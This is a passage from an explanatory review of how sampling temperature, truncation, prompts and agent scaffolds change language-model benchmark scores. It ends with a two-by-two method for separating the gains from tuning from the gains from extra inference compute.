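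Losses of 15 to 27 points on code show how much a badly chosen default could lower a score, but they don't measure how far published scores from that period fell short. Evaluators already used greedy decoding for GSM8K by convention, so most published GSM8K scores avoided the problem. The newer models in the experiment by Orly and colleagues are also much less sensitive to temperature. Moving from the best temperature to 1.0 lowered scores on the LiveCodeBench questions each model could solve by 0.6 points for GPT OSS and 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. The two studies used different coding tests, so the comparison is rough. The newer models may be less sensitive because later training concentrates probability on good answers. Song and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Training Llama-3-8B further on human preferences reduced the variation between sampled runs on several benchmarks.

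Their paper is better known for its results with many attempts, for which they sampled up to 128 answers from Llama-3-8B. When an oracle picked the best answer, the model scored 98.3% on GSM8K and 92.1% on HumanEval, ahead of GPT-4-Turbo's single-attempt averages of 83.8% and 84.1%. When either of two reward models, which are trained to score answers, replaced the oracle, the scores were still 84.2% and 85.7% on GSM8K but only 62.2% and 60.4% on HumanEval.

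The size of the HumanEval gain depends on the baseline. A score of about 61% is nearly double the sampled average of 31.8%, but the gain over a single greedy answer, which scores 58.5%, is 2 to 4 points and takes up to 128 times as many answers. Much of the apparent benefit of choosing among samples came from making up for the accuracy lost by sampling at temperature 1.0.

### Truncation and repetition penalties

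Temperature interacts with the rules that discard unlikely tokens. One such rule is min-p, whose benefits some researchers dispute. Orly and colleagues tested it on hard Hi-ToM questions. With plain sampling, Qwen3-0.6B solved 8.9% of them at its best temperature, 1.275, but only 1.8% at 2.0. With the best min-p value, it solved 10.4% at 2.0. Mistral solved 6.2% with plain sampling at its best temperature and 7.3% with min-p at 2.0.

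To avoid crediting settings that scored well by chance, the paper chose settings on a random half of the questions and measured the gain on the other half. The gain was positive in nearly all of 400 random splits. However, the models usually fail these questions, so a gain of 1.2 to 1.5 points on them would be smaller on the full benchmark. The paper also did not test min-p at the temperatures that worked best without it, so it is unclear whether the gain requires such a high temperature.

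For Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 1.5, min-p raised the score from 6.6% to 9.7% and shortened the average answer by more than a third. This is strictly a tuning gain, since the model used less inference compute. However, the starting point was poor, because 1.5 is higher than the best temperature for single attempts without truncation.

A repetition penalty changes the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the prompt or the answer. Values above 1.0 discourage repetition, values below 1.0 encourage it, and 1.0 has no effect. When Song and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.8 to 1.2 on Llama-3-8B, the default of 1.0 was usually best, though not for every task. GSM8K scores were highest at 0.9. They suggest that solving a word problem involves restating its numbers and conditions, which a penalty makes harder. AlpacaEval scores improved slightly at 1.2.

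### Small effects, noisy tests and untested models

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonBENCH* that average scores for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, changed only marginally between temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. They tested the model on arithmetic puzzles, science problems and sonnet writing, using three reasoning strategies that organise many calls to the model into something like a search. By contrast, clearer prompts and more tolerant answer parsing raised the average scores of all ten strategies in the wider study by 4 to 21 points.

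Repeated runs also varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. A commercial service can add randomness, for example by processing requests in different batches, and some strategies make random choices too. A single greedy run is therefore still a noisy measurement, and the differences between single runs at several temperatures may be mostly noise.

Small effects are harder to detect on small benchmarks. In the Epoch AI test mentioned earlier, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond depending on the prompt and temperature, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, randomness in the model's sampling alone can give a single run's score a standard deviation of up to 3 points. A test of that size can rule out a large effect, but it could easily miss gains of one or two points like those seen on LiveCodeBench.

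Temperature may matter more for models that tend to get stuck in loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026) studied quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Qwen3-32B scored 93.0% on MATH-500 with 16-bit weights and 65.0% with 2-bit weights, both at its developers' recommended temperature of 0.6. The 2-bit model often repeated the same steps until it ran out of tokens, and in about one case in six it never finished its reasoning.

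Some of these loops began after the model had already found an answer. Alimaskina and colleagues added software that detects a loop and either submits the earlier answer or, if there is none, starts again with the 16-bit model. This raised the score to 73.2% without changing the temperature. Greedy decoding would probably make loops harder to escape, because it has no randomness to interrupt repetition once that becomes the most probable continuation. A model that rarely loops has less to gain from random sampling.

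None of these experiments tested a range of temperatures on a closed frontier model. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in its day, only with greedy decoding and at a temperature of 1.0. Potatmitis and colleagues included newer closed models but varied the temperature only for GPT-4.1 Nano, and Orly and colleagues left state-of-the-art systems to future work. The small gains for GPT OSS and Qwen3-8B suggest that a frontier model already running at a sensible temperature would gain little from further tuning on a single attempt, but this extrapolates from much smaller models.

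## How much prompts and agent software change scores

Changing the prompt can affect a score much more than changing the temperature, mainly because some prompts make a model write out its reasoning before it answers. In tests on models from 2024 and 2025, such prompts added about 5 points on average. Today's flagship models reason by default, and rewording their prompts usually makes little difference. For agents, switching the scaffold (the software around the model) has changed scores by 10 points or more, but in 2026 tests with repeated runs, most good scaffolds scored within about 5 points of one another.

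### Replacing HELM's fixed prompts

HELM, the Stanford suite, typically gives every model the same prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested how much the choice of prompt matters. They ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks: GSM8K, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and four medical tests. The temperature was 0 throughout, and HELM's own code marked the answers. They compared five prompting methods:

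- The HELM baseline contains an instruction and the question, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning.
- The restructured prompt puts the same instruction into a template from DSPy, a software library for building prompts.
- The chain-of-thought prompt uses that template and asks for step-by-step reasoning.
- BFRS adds solved examples, which it finds by random search.
- MIPROv2 searches for both the examples and the wording of the instruction.

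BFRS (bootstrap few-shot with random search) runs the model on training questions. Whenever an output scores well, it saves the question and output as a possible example. It then draws random sets of up to three examples, adds each set to the prompt and scores the model on validation questions. After 16 trials, it keeps the prompt with the highest score.

MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way. It also has a language model propose instructions, based on a summary of the dataset, some examples and the results of earlier trials. It then uses the combinations tried so far to estimate which instruction and examples are likely to score well together, tests a promising combination and updates the estimate. It ran for 13 trials.

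Both optimizers take their examples from training questions and compare prompts on separate validation questions. The GSM8K split had 6,725 training, 100 validation and 1,000 test questions. Aali and colleagues state that neither optimizer has access to the test set, which prevents it from choosing a prompt because it happens to suit the test questions.

The reported dataset sizes suggest, though, that the optimizers may have seen test questions on two benchmarks. For MedBullets, one of the medical tests, the training and validation questions add up to 308, exactly the size of the test set. For GPQA they add up to 448, and the test set has 446. If these are mostly the same questions, the overlap would inflate only the optimizers' scores, which were barely higher than those of plain chain of thought.

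The table gives each model's average score over the seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | HELM baseline | Restructured | Chain of thought | BFRS | MIPROv2 | Best minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| o3-mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
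| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

Each model's best prompt beat the baseline by about 6 points on average. The gain was largest for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, and lowest for o3-mini, the only reasoning model. Aali and colleagues chose each model's best prompt after scoring all five on the test set, which biases the gain upwards. The bias is probably small, because using chain of thought for every model would have gained 5.7 points without choosing a prompt for each one.

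### Where the gain comes from

Most of the gain over the HELM baseline came from asking the models to reason. The average score across the six models was 60.5% with the HELM baseline, 61.4% with the restructured prompt, 66.2% with chain of thought and 66.3% with the optimizers.

A test on MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations, also supports this. Aali and colleagues compared three prompts that include a reasoning step with three that don't. The three without it were the HELM baseline and versions of the two optimized prompts with that step left out. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without the reasoning step and 21.7% with it, while GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without it and 26.8% with it.

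The small validation sets may partly explain why the optimizers added so little. A score of 66% on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the search could easily miss a prompt that was one or two points better. On MMLU-Pro, where the optimizers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions, MIPROv2's prompt for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5%, 12 points below chain of thought and 8 below the baseline. Optimization helped Qwen3 4B more on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It scored 78.8% with MIPROv2, up from 75.3% with chain of thought.

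Aali and colleagues measure each method's overhead by the tokens it adds to the prompt. Compared with the baseline, the restructured prompt adds 138 tokens per question, chain of thought 164, BFRS 1,741 and MIPROv2 1,816. Chain of thought therefore gains 4.8 points over the restructured prompt for only 26 more prompt tokens. But these figures leave out the reasoning the model has to write, because outputs were capped at under 200 tokens. A multiple-choice answer without reasoning can be a single letter, so even 100 tokens of reasoning would make the output many times longer. At least part of the 4.8-point gain therefore comes from extra compute, while the 0.9-point gain from the restructured prompt is closer to a tuning gain.

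The gain also depends on the baseline. Aali and colleagues chose a common HELM configuration without chain of thought to measure how sensitive scores are to the prompt. A leaderboard that already prompts models to reason, as two of the four GPQA-Diamond programs compared earlier do, would have gained almost nothing on average from their optimizers.

Even a prompt that asks for the answer alone doesn't always prevent reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of getting direct answers. They either asked for the final answer without any working, or forced one by writing its opening themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. On MATH-500, Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model run with its reasoning mode off, scored 16.0 points higher with chain of thought than with forced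 answers, but only 2.7 points higher than when asked for the answer alone. When asked for the answer alone, it had still written long answers to 79% of the questions. An ordinary benchmark score for this model would already include most of the benefit of chain of thought, so it would be only about 3 points too low.

The same experiment shows how solved examples can lower a score. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open models five GSM8K problems before each question, with only the answers and no reasoning. When answer length was not limited, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on average because the share of long answers dropped from 44% to 4%. When the models had to answer briefly both with and without the examples, the examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples were useful, but they also led the models to stop reasoning, which lowered accuracy by more than the examples otherwise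 raised it.

Because models differ in how much they reason unprompted, a fixed prompt can distort rankings. The order changed on five of the seven HELM benchmarks when each model was given its best prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the baseline prompt. With chain of thought, Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the two are best treated as tied. Over all seven benchmarks, o3-mini stayed first, but its lead over Claude shrank from 6 points to 3.

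A prompt that helps on one task can hurt on another. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reproduced four benchmarks (MMLU, ScienceQA, SceMQA and MatSciBench). Prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising or lowering it depending on the type of task. This supports tuning prompts for each task, since applying the same improved prompt to every benchmark would lower some of the scores.

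### Prompts for reasoning models

A reasoning model has less to gain from a prompt that asks for reasoning. In the HELM experiment, o3-mini did best with the restructured prompt and slightly worse with chain of thought. Most of its 2.3-point gain came from GPQA, where its score rose by 9 points, and GSM8K, where it rose by 5. On each of the other five benchmarks its score changed by less than 2 points, rising on three and falling on two. Since the restructured prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the improvement may have come from clearer instructions about the answer format.

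Newer reasoning models seem to respond even less to changes in the prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, with no added prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scores were equivalent across prompts to within 2 points. Scores of 97% to 99% left almost no room for improvement, but a worse prompt could have lowered them, and none of the prompts tested did so.

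Prompting a model to put in more effort also does little. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tried several such prompts on reasoning models, and the best one lengthened the reasoning by 10% to 15%, with equal or slightly better accuracy.

Frontier models still score lower when prompts are badly written. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and spacing changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6.5 points, while paraphrasing lowered it by less than half a point. Benchmark prompts rarely contain many typos, so the paraphrasing result better indicates how much an evaluator could gain by rewording them.

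At least one result goes in the other direction. *PromptFlow* (2025) optimized prompts for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen-Max, which answers directly. QwQ-32B improved more, both at sorting texts into categories and at finding names in them. These tasks depend on the benchmark's conventions, such as whether a job title counts as part of a name, which a prompt can state but a model cannot work out by reasoning. Two models are too few to establish a trend, though, and the automatic optimizer in the engineering benchmark described earlier produced no general improvement.

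### Scaffolds on software tasks

Reasoning does not make up for a lack of tools. When *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* removed tool access from MatSciBench, a materials science test, the score of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 74% to 38%. That drop is several times larger than any prompt effect in the paper. In an agent, the scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", provides the tools.

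In early comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold had a large effect on scores. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that, on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median difference between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points.

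These ranges probably overstate what a better scaffold adds. Scores for the same model in the same scaffold, submitted on different dates, differed by a median of 5.4 points. Leaderboard entries may also differ in the number of attempts, which is a difference in compute rather than scaffold.

The choice of agent software seems to affect scores less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, lists scores of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, 52.8% to 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74.2% to 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. These ranges can only suggest a trend, because the survey includes just two or three scaffolds per model and the scaffolds differ between models.

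Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds matter as much as models. Epoch AI concluded in its review of SWE-bench Verified that they do, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimated that scaffold effects span 38 points and model effects 48. However, a span depends on the extremes, so one poor scaffold can widen it. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) estimated an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an effect specific to the pair. Across 166 leaderboard runs, models accounted for 53% of the variance in ability and scaffolds for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the two effects are almost impossible to separate. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap, the shares were 81% and 14%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, they were 88% and 8%.

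Scaffolds can have a large effect even when they account for a small share of the variance, if the models in the sample differ widely. Bulut's estimate for the 35 runs implies that a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten scaffolds.

Liu and Han (2026) ran a more direct test in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, using seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in the same three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long system prompts and tools for searching and editing files. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Liu and Han also repeated runs without changes to see how much the results vary by chance.

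No agent scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. Across the four models run on the easier set, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve pairwise scaffold comparisons. On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, no more than repeating the same run did, while switching models changed 26%.

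In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. When Liu and Han checked two models for tasks that one scaffold solved and another didn't, the same scaffold had the advantage in the next run only 5 times out of 12, so any gain from choosing the better scaffold for each task would mostly have been luck.

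Scaffolds from a model's own developer do not seem to have a general advantage either. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 53 engineering tasks with three runs each. Both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI agents, compared the time horizons of models run with different agent software. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and METR's own simple agent software for Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and METR's software for GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result.

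A comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, suggests the opposite. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper takes both figures from other evaluations, and differences in token limits or other settings may account for part of the gap.

Default scaffolds have lowered some published scores. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, key models scored significantly higher after Epoch AI upgraded its setup in February 2026 and re-evaluated them. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from tuning.

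### Where scaffold effects are still large

Some large differences come from a single setting inside the scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of Liu and Han's larger task set in OpenCode, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. When a response reached the output limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, although this could be chance (p = 0.076).

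Such effects don't carry over to other models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar exception when it ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in the Pi scaffold than in the other two.

The largest recent effect was measured on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and observing, and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These scores exclude attempts that failed because of a software fault. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the difference from 28 points to 14.

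Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus had the largest gap of the five models. This result is hard to generalize because reasoning was off in every run, so the planner may have done thinking that the model would normally do itself. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search tool. A third scaffold, which planned first and had the same tools as the planner-actor-rater design, gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so much of the gap could come from the tools.

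Scaffolds often change the cost of a run more than its score. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode on Liu and Han's hard tasks, with no detectable gain in score. A scaffold that uses fewer tokens can also score higher. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites two results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0: 57.8% with 3.9 million input tokens in one scaffold, and 52.1% with 256.9 million in another. The lower-scoring scaffold used more than 65 times as many input tokens, so the other scaffold's 5.7-point lead cannot come from extra compute spent reading more text.

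## Separating the gain from tuning from the gain from extra samples

Many of the changes described so far, such as chain-of-thought prompts and new scaffolds, can improve the settings and increase inference compute at the same time. An evaluator can separate the tuning gain from the compute gain by testing the same model with default and tuned settings, each at a small and a large compute budget.

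Wang and colleagues published all four scores in 2023. They used EcoOptiGen, their program for finding the best inference settings within a budget. They tested older models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to current models, but the design works for any model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. MATH is a set of competition math problems, of which they used the easiest level here, and APPS is a set of programming problems.

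| Benchmark | Default, small budget | Tuned, small budget | Default, large budget | Tuned, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.5 | 52.1 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| MATH | 37.8 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 77.1 |
| APPS | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The defaults are HELM's settings, and the small budget is the number of tokens those settings used. The large budget allows an average of 1,000 tokens per problem, counting the prompt and every response. Wang and colleagues tested the defaults at the large budget by keeping HELM's other settings and raising the number of responses until token use matched that of the tuned run. A problem counted as solved if any of the responses was correct.

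### How EcoOptiGen tunes

EcoOptiGen chose settings using 20 example problems from each of these benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues then scored those settings on separate test problems. With the model fixed, the search covered the temperature or top-p (never both), the token limit, the number of responses and, on HumanEval, four wordings of the prompt.

In each trial, the program picks a combination of settings, runs it on the examples and measures the average score and token use. A combination that exceeds the token budget per problem scores zero. The program uses the results so far to pick the next combination and stops when the search has used a million tokens. If every trial used 1,000 tokens on each of 20 examples, the search could run 50 trials.

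EcoOptiGen starts each trial with fewer responses and examples and abandons it once the cost is clearly too high, which allowed 2 to 27 times as many trials. Without this pruning, the same search reached only 49.3% on HumanEval at the large budget, 21 points below the default settings with more responses. A "tuned" score is therefore only the best result a particular search found.

A search allowance that is too small can hide the benefit of a larger inference budget. On APPS, the tuned score fell from 10% to 7% when the budget per problem rose from 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, because each trial used more of the allowance and the program could run fewer trials. Doubling the search allowance raised the score to 12%.

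### HumanEval: mostly extra samples

On HumanEval, tuning and extra samples together raised the score by 32.7 points, from 46.5% to 79.2%. If tuning comes first, it adds 5.6 points and the extra samples then add 27.1. If the extra samples come first, they add 23.6 points and tuning then adds 9.1. Averaged over the two orders, tuning contributes about 7 points and extra samples about 25.

The two orders disagree because the changes interact. The interaction is the amount by which the gain from tuning differs between the two budgets:

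interaction = S(tuned, large) − S(default, large) − S(tuned, small) + S(default, small)

Here S is the score, and the model and task stay the same. On HumanEval, the interaction is 79.2 − 70.1 − 52.1 + 46.5, or 3.5 points. The total gain is the sum of the gains from tuning alone (5.6), extra samples alone (23.6) and the interaction (3.5). Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made assigns half of the interaction to each change, but this split matters little when the interaction is this small.

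### MATH: neither change works alone

On MATH, tuning alone added 3.6 points and extra samples alone added 2.5, but the two together added 39.3. The other 33.2 points, about 84% of the total, are the interaction, the gain that appears only when both changes are made. Averaging over the two orders of making the changes credits tuning with 20.2 points and extra samples with 19.1, but most of each share comes from the interaction.

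The likely reason is the default temperature of 0, at which the model gives almost the same response every time, so drawing more responses adds little. Tuning could raise the temperature and make the responses differ. For MATH with a budget of 2,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues list tuned settings of a temperature of 1, a limit of 193 tokens per response and 26 responses. HumanEval's default temperature was 0.2, so its extra responses already varied enough to help.

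A simplified example shows that this makes the split arbitrary. Suppose greedy decoding solves 40% of the problems, while at temperature 1 each attempt has a 35% chance of solving each problem. With one attempt, tuning keeps the temperature at 0 and gains nothing. Five greedy attempts also gain nothing, because they are identical. Five attempts at temperature 1 solve 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of the problems. The whole 48-point gain is credited to whichever change the evaluator makes second.

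The size of the tuning gain also depends on which settings count as the default. Few people who want 20 different answers would sample at temperature 0. If the default for repeated sampling were a temperature of, say, 0.7, most of the 36.8 points that tuning added at the large budget would probably count as a gain from compute.

### Limits of the experiment

The MATH scores at the large budget are higher than a user could expect because they rely on oracle selection, which counts a problem as solved if any response is correct. Oracle selection is more realistic for HumanEval, since a programmer may already have tests to run.

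The test sets were also small. Every HumanEval score in the experiment is a multiple of 1/144, so the test set was probably the 144 problems left after 20 of the benchmark's 164 went to tuning. If so, tuning at the small budget raised the number of problems solved from 67 to 75. That difference of eight problems (5.6 points) has a standard error of about 6 points if the two scores are independent. The HumanEval interaction is five problems and could easily be zero. MATH had a few hundred test problems, and its small-budget tuning gain is also about the size of its standard error, but its interaction is several times larger than chance would explain.

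Wang and colleagues shortened some of HELM's prompts to save money, so their default scores are not HELM's published ones. They put one worked example in the MATH prompt instead of HELM's eight and removed both examples from the APPS prompt. HELM's full prompts might have given higher default scores and smaller gains from tuning.

EcoOptiGen could also adjust the number of responses at the small budget. It could shorten the responses and use the saved tokens to draw another, so the tuned score may come from more than one attempt. This is still a gain from tuning because the compute is the same, but it could not be reproduced on a leaderboard that allows only one attempt.

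Tuning also did little for summarisation. On XSum, a set of news articles, the score for overlap with a reference summary rose from 14.0 to 14.4 at both budgets. On this task, the software submitted the response with the highest average probability per token under the model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this selection method doesn't match how the benchmark is scored.

### Majority votes and changes in ranking

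AG2's *Does Model and Inference Parameter Matter in LLM Applications?* (2023) describes a later test that replaced oracle selection with a majority vote. EcoOptiGen again tuned on 20 examples, with the prompt fixed and a target cost of $0.02 per problem. It could choose between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which cost more than ten times as much.

On Level 2 algebra problems, the second-easiest level, EcoOptiGen chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 92% with tuned settings, compared with 70% for GPT-4 with default settings. The 22-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the model, the sampling settings and possibly the number of votes all changed. Separating these effects would require at least a score for untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same number of votes.

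The harder problems give better evidence that tuning itself raises accuracy. EcoOptiGen chose GPT-4 on Levels 4 and 5, so the model was the same before and after tuning. Accuracy rose from 44% to 56% on Level 4 and from 20% to 35% on Level 5, and Wang and colleagues report that the tuned runs cost less than the untuned ones. These gains therefore came from tuning, although the model did not reason at length before answering.

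Tuning with a budget of 2,000 tokens also changed which GPT-3.5 model ranked best on three of the four main benchmarks. In HELM, code-davinci-002 was ahead on HumanEval, but after tuning text-davinci-003 led by 86.1% to 81.9%. On APPS, text-davinci-003 was also behind before tuning and led by 21% to 7% afterward. These reversals may be due as much to extra samples as to tuning, since Wang and colleagues did not publish all four scores for each model. The budget can also change the order. On MATH, text-davinci-003 was slightly ahead at 2,000 tokens, but code-davinci-002 did better at low budgets.

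### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full design on current models with matched token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues varied the token budget under one scaffold, so they tested only the effect of compute. They caution that small gains from a larger budget don't rule out bigger gains from using the same compute differently.

The closest counterpart is *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which compared original and optimized scaffolds with one attempt per question and with many. A coding agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds and proposed revisions, and the researchers chose a version based on its results on validation questions. For GPT-OSS-20B on LawBench, where the model predicts the charges in a legal case, optimization added 25.1 points with one attempt but only 3.0 points when the best of 64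 attempts counted.

The interaction is therefore about −22 points, the opposite of the result on MATH. With 64 attempts, the original scaffold solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once. The optimized scaffold solved 49 of those and seven others. It mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and extra attempts have much the same effect when an oracle picks the answer. On MATH, by contrast, the default settings prevented extra attempts from helping at all.

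Extra attempts also fail when a scaffold keeps the model from reaching the answer. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and the original scaffold sometimes repeated the question as its second search. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, it never retrieved the necessary article in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold searched for the right person, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

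Kim and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens. If the optimized scaffold uses more tokens per attempt, some of its gain comes from the extra compute. They also compared optimizing the scaffold with raising reasoning effort on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. With one attempt and with 128, GPT-OSS-120B did better using the original scaffold at high effort than using either of two optimized scaffolds at medium effort. The main comparison does not include an optimized scaffold at high effort.

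### Why tuning must be repeated at each budget

The settings that work best when a model is sampled once may not be best when it is sampled many times. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two prompts and two questions. The last two columns average over both questions, and a tied vote counts as half a success.

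| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | One answer | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 90% | 65% | 63% |
| Second | 62% | 62% | 62% | 77% |

Voting helps when the model's most common answer is correct and hurts when it is wrong. The first prompt does better with a single answer, but with that prompt the vote usually picks a wrong answer to the first question. An evaluator who tuned the prompt using single answers and then added voting would keep the first prompt and conclude that voting lowers the score.

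Mahmud and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with Llama 3.3 70B on MATH. Across six tasks, two of them artificial, choosing the prompt and the number of samples together, rather than one after the other, increased the reward by up to 25% in relative terms. This reward subtracts the cost of the answers.

The gain from extra samples also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a GSM8K question that a model answers correctly 64% of the time when the prompt asks it to state general principles first. Nearly all its errors are the same wrong answer, which it gives 35% of the time. With a plain chain-of-thought prompt, the model is right only 60% of the time, but its errors are split equally between two wrong answers. The first prompt still leads by 70.9% to 69.6% when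 the answer is chosen by majority vote over three samples, but the plain prompt leads by 76.9% to 75.7% with five.

Liu and colleagues tested eight prompting strategies on six models, including GPT-4o mini, and six benchmarks. With enough samples, plain chain of thought had the highest average score on every model, whether they compared the strategies at equal numbers of samples or at equal cost. Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature for pass@k changes with the number of samples. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) found the same for majority votes.

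### Matching the cost

In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote that uses the same amount of compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) makes that comparison for seven methods on small Qwen2.5 models and two maths benchmarks.

Mirzaei generated 16 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them to plot majority-vote accuracy against tokens used. The study then compared each method with repeated sampling at the same number of tokens. No method reliably beat repeated sampling in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. On the 7B model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion, in which the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again, scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

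Researchers also need to measure how much compute a method uses instead of assuming it. The original version of Reflexion retries only when the model labels its answer wrong. The smallest model labeled every answer correct, so the method never retried and used about as much compute as a single chain of thought.

### A procedure for separating the gains

The following steps apply the two-by-two design to any model. The larger budget can be used for more samples, longer reasoning or more agent steps.

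1. Fix the model, the questions, the marking rule and the method of choosing among several answers. Use a method that is open to a real user, such as a majority vote. If the score relies on an oracle, report it separately.
2. Write down the default settings, including how they will use the larger budget. If the default temperature is 0 and the extra compute goes to more samples, add a second baseline with an ordinary sampling temperature. Otherwise tuning gets the credit for a change that almost anyone drawing several answers would make.
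3. Set a small and a large budget in tokens or money. Count prompts, hidden reasoning, critiques and discarded attempts.
4. Divide the questions into a tuning set and a held-out split, so that settings don't get credit for scoring well by chance.
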